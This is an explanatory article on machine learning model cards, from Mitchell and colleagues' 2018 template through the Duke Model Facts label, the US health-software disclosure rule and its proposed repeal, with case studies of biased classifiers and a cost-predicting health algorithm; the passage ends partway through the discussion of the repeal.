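# Model cards: what they document about a machine learning model, and whether they explain what it learned

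## What a model card is and what it reports

A model card is a short, structured document that developers publish with a trained machine learning model. It covers who built the model, what it is for, what data they used to train and test it, and how well it performs for different groups. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) while working at Google, and they intended each card to be one or two pages long.

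People disagree about how useful model cards are. Some think a card gives buyers and regulators what they need to choose a model and monitor it. Sceptics reply that hardly anyone reads the cards, or that no card can state what a neural network learned from its data. Others think good tests matter more than any account of what the network learned. Much of the evidence comes from medicine. Starting in 2025, US regulators required developers of certified health record software to disclose 31 items like those in a model card, called source attributes, but in October 2026 they decided to drop the requirement.

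### How a network learns

Most of the models discussed here are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. No person chooses the weights. The computer converts an input, such as a photograph or a comment, into numbers, combines them with the weights through successive layers of arithmetic, and produces an output, often a score between 0 and 1.

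Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The developer gathers examples labelled with the right answer. The computer scores a batch of them, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this batch after batch, many thousands of times. To test the result, the developer runs the network on labelled examples not used in training and counts the errors.

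The developer cannot learn from this procedure which features of the input the weights rely on. The computer only compares scores with labels, so the weights can come to rely on any feature that helps match the labels, even one unrelated to the task.

Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, built a filter for toxic comments. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had sorted into toxic and non-toxic. The network did well when tested on another 31,866 comments, but early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

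The cause was in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If the training comments were toxic at the same rate as the test comments (9.6%), then about 58% of the comments containing the word were toxic. A network that treats the word as a sign of abuse will therefore match the label on most of these comments, and on most of those in the test too, because the test comments come from the same place. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. Dixon and colleagues point out that such a network can take context into account. The training data contained too few harmless uses of the word to force the network to distinguish them from abusive ones.

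After seeing good test results, Jigsaw's developers audited the raters' labels, but users still found false alarms, according to Google's developer lesson *Pinpointing the Bias*. Only a second audit showed that most training comments mentioning race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that such systems often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels.

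### Counting errors

Test results come down to counts. Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a certain disease, with these results:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A doctor seeing a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value instead, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't have the disease, here 810 of 830, or about 98%.

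Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. Suppose the same model is used at a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 are ill, and its sensitivity and specificity don't change. It flags 8 of the 10 ill patients and 99 of the 990 others, so its positive predictive value drops from 47% to 7%. A doctor there would be right to treat its warnings differently.

All of these figures also depend on a threshold, the score above which the model flags someone. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. If two cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-cases score 0.6 and 0.1, the case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

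A model can have an excellent average score and still perform badly for one group, so disaggregated evaluation reports separate results for separate groups or conditions. Dixon and colleagues repaired their biased filter by adding to its training data 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the troublesome words. On the general test, the biased version had an average AUROC of 0.960 and the repaired one 0.959, so anyone choosing on that figure alone would have picked the biased version. The improvement appeared only on a special test of sentences about identity groups, where the score rose from 0.952 to 0.960.

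### What prompted the proposal

When Mitchell and colleagues wrote, such failures tended to surface after a model was in use, because the people affected complained. Their leading example is Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab who found that commercial face recognition software did not detect her face. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, then tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified darker-skinned women at rates of up to 34.7%, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. According to the project's page, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, the test used 1,270 faces, and a coin toss would be right half the time.

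Timnit Gebru co-wrote both *Gender Shades* and the model card paper. The main requirement of a model card is that whoever releases a model should break down its results by group before someone else has to, which seems to make the method of *Gender Shades* a routine practice.

Model cards adapt a practice from electronics, where manufacturers publish datasheets that give a component's performance under various test conditions. In 2018, Gebru and other colleagues had already applied that idea to machine learning with "datasheets for datasets", which record what a dataset contains and how people gathered it. Mitchell and colleagues present model cards as the companion document for models trained on such data. They also liken their proposal to TRIPOD, a statement of what medical researchers should report about a model that predicts a diagnosis or an outcome. To support reporting results by group,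 they cite older industries such as car manufacturing, where crash tests used no dummies with typically female proportions until researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

The paper went online in October 2018, and its authors presented it in January 2019 at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

### The nine sections

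The template has nine sections. The right-hand column below shows how Mitchell and colleagues filled them in for the first of their two examples, a network that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer states | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version, what type, how they trained it, whom to contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1; a neural network trained first on face recognition, then on smiles |
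| Intended use | Tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses out of scope | Cartoon smiles on photos, details for blind people, finding smiling pictures; unsuitable for detecting emotions |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance, and which of these the developer tested | Tested: gender and age. Relevant but untested: race, skin type, camera, lighting, humidity |
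| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds, estimates of uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, how the developer prepared them | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same details where possible, otherwise a minimum | The training portion of CelebA |
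| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken against them, uses that call for special care | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, further tests, the ideal test data | No labels for race or skin type; only two gender classes |

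The out-of-scope uses section lets a developer warn against predictable mistakes, such as running a model made for black-and-white images on colour ones. Mitchell and colleagues modelled it on the warning labels on food and toys. The factors section requires the developer to list the factors that ought to matter and, separately, those the tests covered, so readers can see any gap between the two. Mitchell and colleagues also want outsiders to have access to the test sets, and they suggest using two sets where one would be too easy. A model meant for a fairly uniform workplace, for example, could be tested on one set that matches the staff and another that includes people it may handle less well, such as children and the elderly.

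The model card template has a place for "intersectional" results, which cover combined groups such as Black women. The case for combining groups has a legal history. In a failed 1976 lawsuit, Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired plenty of women, as secretaries, and plenty of Black people, as factory workers. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. A test report that gives one result for women and one for Black people can similarly miss a model's poor performance on Black women. Combined groups are smaller, which makes their results less certain, so the metrics section includes confidence intervals.

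Two passages in the paper bear on whether a card can explain a model. The first is the note beside the training data heading, which begins, "May not be possible to provide in practice." Mitchell and colleagues explain that the data may belong to a company or be covered by a confidentiality agreement. In that case, they want the developer to provide at least the distribution of groups in the data, and anything else that might alert people to biases the model has picked up. This is a sensible fallback, but it can leave out a lot. In the Jigsaw case, the evidence that explained the false alarms was a count of words in the training data. A card that gave only the share of comments about gay people, without the share of those that raters had marked as toxic, would have omitted that evidence.

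The second passage concerns methods for explaining a model's outputs. After introducing the nine sections, Mitchell and colleagues write, "Additional details may include, for example, interpretability approaches, such as saliency maps". A saliency map marks the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that most influenced the output. They name two similar methods without elaborating. None of the nine sections has a prompt for such material, and neither of their example cards contains any.

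The template closely fits the purpose that Mitchell and colleagues give in their closing discussion, which is to report "what a trained machine learning model is and how well it works". Elsewhere they go a little further and write that people affected by a model may use its card to "better understand how it works". The template helps with that only if "how it works" means how often the model errs.

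*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) considers it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental, and calls for outside audits and adversarial testing as well. Cards may also help before anyone reads them. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the nine sections as a way to encourage more responsible practice while developers are still building the model, since a developer with a blank space for results by age has a reason to test by age.

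### The smile detector

The smile detector's card reports four error rates, each equal to one minus a measure from the hospital example. The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that the model misses (one minus sensitivity). The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that it labels as smiling (one minus specificity). The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" predictions that are wrong (one minus the positive predictive value), and the false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" predictions that are wrong (one minus the negative predictive value). At the chosen threshold, all four rates are between 0.04 and 0.14.

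Bar charts then split the rates by gender and age. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, so when the model labels an older man as smiling, it is more likely to be wrong. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, which means the model misses more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may be a poor choice for a varied audience and a better one for an app that picks out "fun moments", where finding a smile matters more than confirming that there is none. One of the intended uses is to provide details for blind people, and a reader could also infer that a blind user has less reason to believe the model when it reports that an older man is smiling.

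The card doesn't explain why the model does worse on older men. The network may classify wrinkles around the mouth as a smile, or older men in CelebA may smile less often. Suppose a detector catches 90% of smiles and wrongly flags 5% of unsmiling faces in every group. About 5% of its "smiling" predictions will be wrong in a group where half the people are smiling, and about 11% in a group where only 30% are. The card also charts the false positive rate, so a reader can check whether that is high for older men too. A high rate would show that the network handles these faces differently, but it wouldn't show why.

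The smile detector's card has no results by skin colour because CelebA has no labels for it, even though a failure on darker-skinned women prompted the whole project. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this gap under caveats, where they cite *Gender Shades*. The format worked as they designed it, since readers learn of the gap, but they still can't tell from the card whether the model fails on darker-skinned women.

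### The toxic-comment classifier

The second of the two model cards that introduced the format covers the toxicity model in Perspective API, a Jigsaw service that scores comments for publishers and online platforms. It is a commercial model related to the filter that Dixon and colleagues studied. The card's intended uses include supporting human moderators and giving people feedback as they write, and it excludes fully automated moderation. The training data section uses the format's exemption. Its first entry is "Proprietary from Perspective API", followed by a short description of the sources, which include Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, and of how paid or volunteer crowd raters supplied the labels.

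Mitchell and colleagues tested the model on artificial sentences, using a method from Dixon and colleagues, who wrote templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" (harmless) and "I hate all ___" (toxic). They filled the blanks with about fifty identity terms, producing 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Every group therefore appears in the same sentences. Real comments contain more abuse of some groups than others, which would make it hard to tell whether the model or the set of comments was biased.

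The card reports pinned AUC, a variant of AUROC that can reveal bias that the AUROC for a single group misses. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that gives higher scores to every comment containing the word "short", toxic or not. Within the "short" comments, the toxic ones still outrank the harmless ones, so the AUROC for that group is 0.93, the same as for "tall" and "average". The bias appears only when the groups are mixed, because harmless "short" comments then outrank toxic comments about other people. Pinned AUC is therefore the AUROC computed on a sample of comments from the group combined with an equally large sample from the whole collection. In the imaginary case, it is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for each of the other two groups.

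The card compares version 1 of the toxicity model with version 5, and Mitchell and colleagues report that version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual" in particular. The card's own results are in charts. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, give figures for version 1 and the slightly later version 6:

| Identity term | Version 1 | Version 6 |
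|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| gay | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| lesbian | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| transgender | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| heterosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| american | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A moderator in 2018 could have learned from such results to distrust version 1 on any forum where people talk about being gay, and to upgrade. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that each release of a model needs a new edition of its card.

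How biased the model appears also depends on the choice of measure. When Borkan and colleagues deleted half of the harmless test sentences containing the word "gay", version 1's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the model had become less biased, though it had not changed. Pinned AUC is sound only when every group has the same balance of toxic and harmless examples, which is true of the artificial test set but almost never of real comments. *Nuanced Metrics*, by the same team, proposes replacements without this defect. One of them compares only the harmless comments about a group with the toxic comments about everyone else, and falls when the model rates the harmless ones as more toxic. Pinned AUC was a reasonable choice for the test that the card reports. But a reader who saw it on another card, computed on real comments, could easily draw the wrong conclusion and would need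 to know a fair amount of statistics to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that teams might find such biases earlier if they routinely published a card with every launch. That seems right for biases that somebody already suspects. In this case, users had complained about identity terms before the researchers drew up their list of terms by hand. If the card had broken down its results by the wrong factors, the model would have looked unbiased.

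Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so outsiders will no longer be able to repeat the test.

### From model cards to system cards

Tools that made model cards easy to fill in helped the format spread. In July 2020, Google Research's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* announced software with a fixed set of fields and a template that turns them into a web page. Google also published cards for its own products. Its *Face Detection* card, for example, breaks down recall (also called sensitivity) by how much of the picture the face fills. Recall ranges from 0.91 to 0.94 and is lowest for very large faces. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, offers a guidebook and a web form for writing cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 cards, though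 that number doesn't measure how fully developers complete them. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a set of rules for releasing models openly, includes a model card and a "data card" that summarises the dataset.

The format is harder to apply to general-purpose models than to a model with one task, such as a smile detector, whose answers are each right or wrong. A chatbot writes code, gives medical advice and drafts letters, so it has no single intended use and no single sensitivity figure. For such models, AI companies publish system cards, which are much longer reports that cover tests of abilities, risks and behaviour. Like a model card, a system card accompanies the model and gives outsiders the results of its makers' tests.

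### Description, prediction and explanation

Some people read a model card to find out who built the model, what data they used, and how it performed in tests. The card's nine sections provide this information when the developer fills them in honestly, and an outsider with access to the data could check it.

A hospital considering buying a model wants to predict how well it will work on the hospital's own patients. Test results are evidence for that, assuming the new patients resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the model's performance. In the hospital example above, only the share of patients who were ill changed, and the positive predictive value fell from 47% to 7%. A buyer who knows the local rate of the disease can correct for that with simple arithmetic. But if the new hospital's scanners or record-keeping also change how the model scores people, sensitivity and specificity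 will change too, and the buyer can't calculate by how much from the card's figures.

An explanation is an account of why the model gives the outputs it does. It can help with prediction, since someone who knows that a filter reacts to the word "gay" can guess how it will behave on a forum nobody has tested. But good predictions are possible without an explanation, and a correct explanation can cover very little. Dixon and colleagues found a fairly convincing explanation of their filter's false alarms without looking inside the network. They counted words in the training data, formed a hypothesis, and retrained the network with 4,620 harmless passages added. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 randomly chosen passages added. On sentences about identity groups, adding the harmless passages raised the AUROC, while adding the random ones lowered it from 0.952 to 0.946. This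 is good evidence that the imbalance in the training data caused the false alarms. But the explanation covers only one mistake, which users had already noticed, and the experiment could not show which other shortcuts the network had learned from the same 127,820 comments.

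## The case for cards as a basis for choosing and overseeing a model

Dixon and colleagues had to run an experiment to explain a single mistake by a filter. A hospital buying a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually has a more practical concern, which is whether the model suits its patients and staff. People who favour model cards argue that a good card answers most of that question. The hospital needs to know what the model predicts, for which patients, how often it is wrong, and where the developer advises against using it, but its purchasing committee can do its job without knowing what the network learned.

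The fixed format matters as much as the content, because when every vendor answers the same questions in the same order, a buyer can easily compare two cards and notice a blank entry. Customers and regulators can also hold a developer to its written answers. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter defending the federal card requirement, points to a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products. Such a case should be easier to bring against a developer that has stated its model's error rates on a card.

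California began asking hospitals in 2022 how they deal with racial bias in the software they buy. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased. They generally couldn't see how the vendor had built it, because the vendor treated that information as proprietary. California's letter reporting these answers gives no counts, and the state was arguing for a particular outcome, but the answers describe the problem that a disclosure rule is meant to fix.

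### Labels on drugs and food

Supporters often compare cards with the labels on medicines. A doctor can prescribe a drug well without knowing how it acts in the body, as long as trials have measured its effects and the label gives the approved uses, doses and warnings. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades without a settled account of how it works. Supporters argue that the same standard should apply to choosing and overseeing a model.

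Research on drug labels also offers some evidence that a standard label is worth producing. Several randomised trials have tested "Drug Facts" boxes, which summarise a medicine's benefits and harms, and Congress later recommended that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consider using them. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) cite this history in support of a label for models in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts*. But those trials were about drugs, and a table of error rates may not help doctors in the same way.

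The comparison is weaker on two other points. A tablet has the same contents in every hospital, but a model's error rates can change with the local patients and record-keeping. The FDA reviews a new prescription drug's label before the drug goes on sale, whereas developers usually write a model's card themselves.

AUROCs on model cards are harder to compare than sugar figures on nutrition labels. Any laboratory would measure roughly the same amount of sugar in a jar, but an AUROC depends on which patients the developer tested. If one sepsis model scores 0.85 and another 0.80, the better score may only mean that its developer's test hospital had more clear-cut cases. A fixed format makes it easy to compare what two vendors disclose, but a buyer needs results on the same patients, ideally its own, to compare how well the models work.

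### The Model Facts label

Sendak and colleagues work at Duke University, where a team built a model that estimates, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. It did well on past records, on data from other hospitals and in live use. The team meant it to prompt early conversations about goals of care and palliative treatment. Someone later asked whether it could also help decide which patients should go to intensive care.

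This reminded the team of an earlier model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It had rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A hospital that used those scores to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld the treatment that had been keeping asthma patients alive. The model's accuracy did not reveal this danger, which arose only when someone used the predictions for a new purpose.

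Sendak and colleagues responded with a one-page label called "Model Facts". It is meant to help clinicians who make decisions with a model's help understand when and how to use the output, and when and how not to. The table follows the sections of the 2020 label, but its fields come from the updated template, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025).

| Section | What the developer fills in |
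|---|---|
| Heading | Model name, hospital, approval date, last update, version |
| Summary | A short description of the model |
| Mechanism | Outcome predicted, form of the output, target population, time of prediction, source and type of input data, place and period of the training data, type of model |
| Validation and performance | How common the condition is, AUROC, and two further measures, for each set of patients tested |
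| Uses and directions | Action the output should prompt, benefits, intended users, suitable decisions, checks before use |
| Warnings | Risks, unsuitable settings and decisions, limits on generalising, when to stop using the model |
| Other information | Exact definition of the outcome, related models, publications, trials, outside tests, funding |

The 2025 template also has sections on fairness and on monitoring after launch, which the 2020 label lacked. The "mechanism" section lists the model's inputs, outputs and type. It doesn't explain how the model produces its outputs, whereas the mechanism on a drug label is how the drug produces its effect.

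The performance section is more useful to a clinician than most published results. Sendak and colleagues object that AUROC gives no practical guidance to someone who has just received an alert, partly because it ignores how common the condition is. The template therefore also includes the sensitivity at a positive predictive value of 20%, which means four false alarms for every real one. If a ward will accept that ratio for sepsis alerts, this figure is the share of sepsis cases it would catch. The template also includes the reverse measure, the share of alarms that are real when the threshold is set to catch 60% of cases. Fixing one measure lets a reader compare models whose developers chose different thresholds.

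That section has separate rows for the training patients, past patients at the same hospital, patients from a later period, patients scored in live use, and patients elsewhere. A reader can see whether the results get worse as the tests get harder, and whether the developer ran the harder tests at all.

Duke wrote the first label for the model behind Sepsis Watch, a warning system that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation introduced in one emergency department in November 2018 and in two more in June 2019. The label warns clinicians not to use the model outside settings where Duke has evaluated it, in intensive care without further evaluation, or after a patient's first episode of sepsis. It also warns them not to let the model assign treatment automatically.

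Some of these warnings follow from the training data. The developers had left out everything recorded after a patient's first episode of sepsis or transfer to intensive care, so the model had no examples of such patients to learn from. Stating this lets a reader predict where the model is unreliable without knowing its weights. The exact definition of the outcome also matters, because doctors don't agree on a single definition of sepsis, and a model's predictions can only be right or wrong relative to the one its developer chose.

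Sendak and colleagues want each hospital that adopts a model to issue a new label with local results, and a committee to approve it, much as hospital committees oversee medicines. That would deal with the main weakness of the drug comparison, but it would require more testing. Duke built its own model and had its own patients to test it on, while a vendor with a hundred customers would need a hundred local tests. The label was also only a proposal, and Sendak and colleagues said that its design needed rigorous testing and that hospitals should not adopt it immediately.

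Duke kept using the format. *Accelerating health system innovation* (2023) describes the institute's methods and lists "Model Facts" sheets as part of its machine learning projects. By then the idea was also about to become part of federal regulation.

### The federal disclosure rule

In January 2024, the US health department published ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), a rule known as HTI-1. ONC, the department's office for health information technology, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health record software. Certified software supports the care given by more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to ONC's web page *HTI-1 Final Rule*. The rule cited the Model Facts label several times, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.

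The disclosure duty began on 1 January 2025 and covered "predictive decision support interventions". The department defined these broadly, as technology that supports decisions using "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data" to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. ONC's guide for clinicians, *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), gives as examples tools that predict sepsis, readmission or missed appointments, tools that estimate kidney function, and language models that write clinical notes. Software that applies rules written by people, such as a reminder based on a clinical guideline, fell into a separate category with 13 items to disclose.

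According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a company that sold certified software had to complete the entries for every predictive tool it supplied as part of the product, even if another company had built the tool. For tools that a hospital built itself or bought elsewhere, the software only had to provide the fields. The rule placed no such duty on a company that sold a standalone AI product and no certified software.

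The 31 source attributes for predictive tools, set out in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), fall into nine groups:

| Group | Items | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Name and contact details, source of funding, what value the tool produces, what type of output it is |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users; whether the tool informs, augments or replaces a clinician's judgement |
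| Cautioned uses | 2 | Tasks, situations and populations to avoid; known risks and limits |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Whom the training data included and excluded, use of variables such as race and sex, how representative the data are, how relevant they are to the place of use |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Approach to making the output fair; steps to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where the outside test took place, who ran it, how representative its patients were, how it worked |
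| Measured performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on data from the training source and on outside data; studies of the effect on patients |
| Monitoring | 4 | How the developer checks validity and fairness over time, including on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool; how it corrects problems |

The list goes further than the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, especially on outside testing and on what happens after launch. Neither has an entry for what the model learned. A developer must state whether race is an input, but doesn't have to say how much the model relies on it, or whether the model relies on a closely related input such as postcode.

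Developers could enter "unknown" for some items, but the department told clinicians to treat missing information as a signal about the tool's quality. For buyers, that reasonably addresses the loophole. A hospital choosing between two sepsis models learns something useful, without doing any statistics, if one was tested at three outside hospitals and the other lists "unknown" under external validation. Clinicians were also free to discuss the entries publicly, so a vendor could lose customers over a poor answer. However, clinicians had no duty to read the entries, and each customer decided which of its staff had access.

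The rule imposed a second duty, which applied whether or not anyone read the entries. For each predictive tool it supplied, the developer had to analyse and reduce risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. It also needed policies for acquiring, managing and using data. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, the developer had to publish a summary of these practices. It had to review the summary every year and give the department detailed records on request. Access to those records brings this closer to how regulators oversee other risky products.

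The department estimated that the rule could save up to $3 billion over ten years in the treatment of sepsis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an outside test of a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals had been using. The model missed about two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. But a disclosure saves money only if someone at the hospital reads it and replaces or adjusts a poor model, and patients then get treatment sooner or staff waste less time on false alarms. The $3 billion is best read as the value of better sepsis prediction, and disclosure might bring about some unknown part of that improvement. In December 2025, the department proposed removing the disclosure requirement, and California wrote its letter in response.

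### The Coalition for Health AI's card

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and universities, designed a card that vendors could use to comply with the rule. The November 2024 draft, CHAI (2024), labels many fields with the paragraph of the regulation they satisfy. It adds other fields that a purchasing committee would want, such as the tool's regulatory approvals, security accreditations and level of clinical risk, and any general-purpose model it uses, like ChatGPT.

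The results section of CHAI's model card has three parts, on usefulness, fairness and safety. For each, the developer states the measure's goal, the result, how to interpret it, what data the test used and why. The developer also labels the test as internal, external, local or prospective, where "internal" means the test patients came from the same population as the training patients. This would discourage a vendor from presenting an easy test as a hard one. CHAI says the card does not replace validation by an independent evaluator.

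In March 2025, CHAI surveyed its members and received more than 150 responses. According to the California Department of Justice, about 90% of respondents rated transparency about AI as important, with particularly strong support for publishing models' limitations and the results of bias tests. The survey is weak evidence of demand from hospitals, because the respondents had joined a group that promotes responsible AI, some of them sell AI, and calling transparency important did not commit them to anything.

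CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) announced that 36 organisations supported rapid adoption of the card. CHAI's list has 12 health systems (including Kaiser Permanente and the Cleveland Clinic), 19 vendors and 5 other supporters, although the California letter describes all 36 as health systems already using the card. CHAI also opened a public registry of completed cards. Healthcare Dive reported that access is free and that developers can upload a card without joining CHAI.

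The best evidence for the card's usefulness comes from CHAI's *Case Study* (2026), which describes an exercise with 15 health systems. The health systems reported spending two weeks to two months reviewing a single AI product, and gathering the information they needed to begin took the longest. They also asked vendors very similar questions about how the developer had validated the model, what the model's limits were and how the developer would monitor it. It therefore makes sense for a vendor to answer these questions once, in a card. Nabla, a clinical AI company that published a card in the registry, found that it already had much of the information, scattered across other documents.

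CHAI has an interest in its card's success, and it gives no figures for how much faster reviews went with one. The health systems also wanted information that the card covered poorly, such as how a vendor responds to incidents and looks after data. Still, the claim that a card speeds up reviews is modest and believable. A card can save a committee weeks of emails, even if the committee must then do its own evaluation. CHAI says that a listing in the registry is not a certification or a recommendation to hospitals.

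### An algorithm that predicted cost

A card might also expose a flaw in a model before it harms anyone. The best-known case where one might have helped is a commercial algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex health needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital.

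The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care and used it as a measure of how ill the patient was. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose two people have the same illnesses, but next year's care will cost $10,000 for one and $7,000 for the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second person as less in need, and a programme that admits only patients with predicted costs above $8,000 will turn that person away.

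Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports these figures.

This looks like an ideal case for a card. The flaw was in what the developer had chosen to predict, and the developer could have stated that choice in one line, as "Outcome: future health care costs". Nobody needed to find out how the algorithm combined its inputs. The remedy, predicting a better measure of health, was equally simple in principle.

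However, the rest of the card could easily have reassured a reader. The California letter cites the study as evidence that removing race from the data does not prevent such bias, so an entry stating that race was not an input would have been true but misleading. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so results by race would not have helped either. Disaggregated evaluation, the main safeguard in Mitchell and colleagues' format, compares a model's outputs with the chosen labels. It can therefore show equal performance across groups even when the labels understate one group's needs.

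Whether a card reveals the problem therefore depends almost entirely on how the developer words the outcome line. The Model Facts template has separate entries for the outcome and its exact definition, which would make it hard to leave out the word "costs". Under the federal rule, developers had to describe the value that the tool produces, and one might have written "a score for the risk of complex health needs", which would have hidden the problem.

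Even if the line had said "costs", a reader would have needed to know that spending understates illness more for Black patients than for White ones to spot the problem. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians could each have missed it because each group lacked a different piece of knowledge. Predicting costs looks sensible at first, since sicker people generally cost more. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) reports that algorithms for these programmes often predict costs instead of needs, so many people had seen the equivalent of that line and gone ahead.

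Most readers in 2018 would probably not have spotted the bias from the outcome line alone. A suspicious reader could have used it to work out the right question, and a hospital could have answered that question from its own records by comparing how ill Black and White patients with the same score were. The checklist could make more readers suspicious because it includes the question of whether the predicted variable is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs. A card could include the same question next to the outcome, and developers could be required to answer it.

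The outcome listed on a card can also be accurate and look harmless even when the way people use the prediction causes harm. The University of California San Francisco reported bias in an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that the clinic could book a second patient into the same slot. The clinic double-booked poorer and marginalised patients more often. On that model's card, the outcome would be listed as "missed appointment". A reader would have to check the intended use and consider who tends to miss appointments before they could tell who would end up waiting.

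## The case that required cards go unread

A model card's line about predicted costs or missed appointments can protect patients only if someone reads and acts on it. On 29 December 2025, just under a year after developers began supplying the 31 source attributes, ONC proposed to drop them, partly because it had seen no sign that anyone was reading them.

The proposal, known as HTI-5, covered much more than AI. It would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven others, including the one containing the source attributes. The public had until 27 February 2026 to comment, and the California Department of Justice sent its letter, signed by Attorney General Rob Bonta, that day.

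The change of government was also a reason for the proposal. When ONC issued the disclosure rule in January 2024, it cited two executive orders by President Biden, one on racial equity and one on safe AI. President Trump revoked both in January 2025 and told agencies to review their actions under the AI order. ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before Biden signed the AI order, but said the attributes and the order had much the same aims. California replied that an executive order can't justify a repeal by itself, and cited court rulings that agencies carrying out a president's wishes must still act on adequate grounds. The case for repeal therefore depends on ONC's four other reasons.

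### ONC's four reasons and California's replies

First, software vendors had told ONC that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with source attributes while caring for patients. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" even one of them, or that the disclosures had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals and clinicians decide which tools to use.

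The claim about clinicians is easy to believe. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert has a few minutes to decide what to do for one patient, and 31 entries about funding, training data and update schedules will rarely help.

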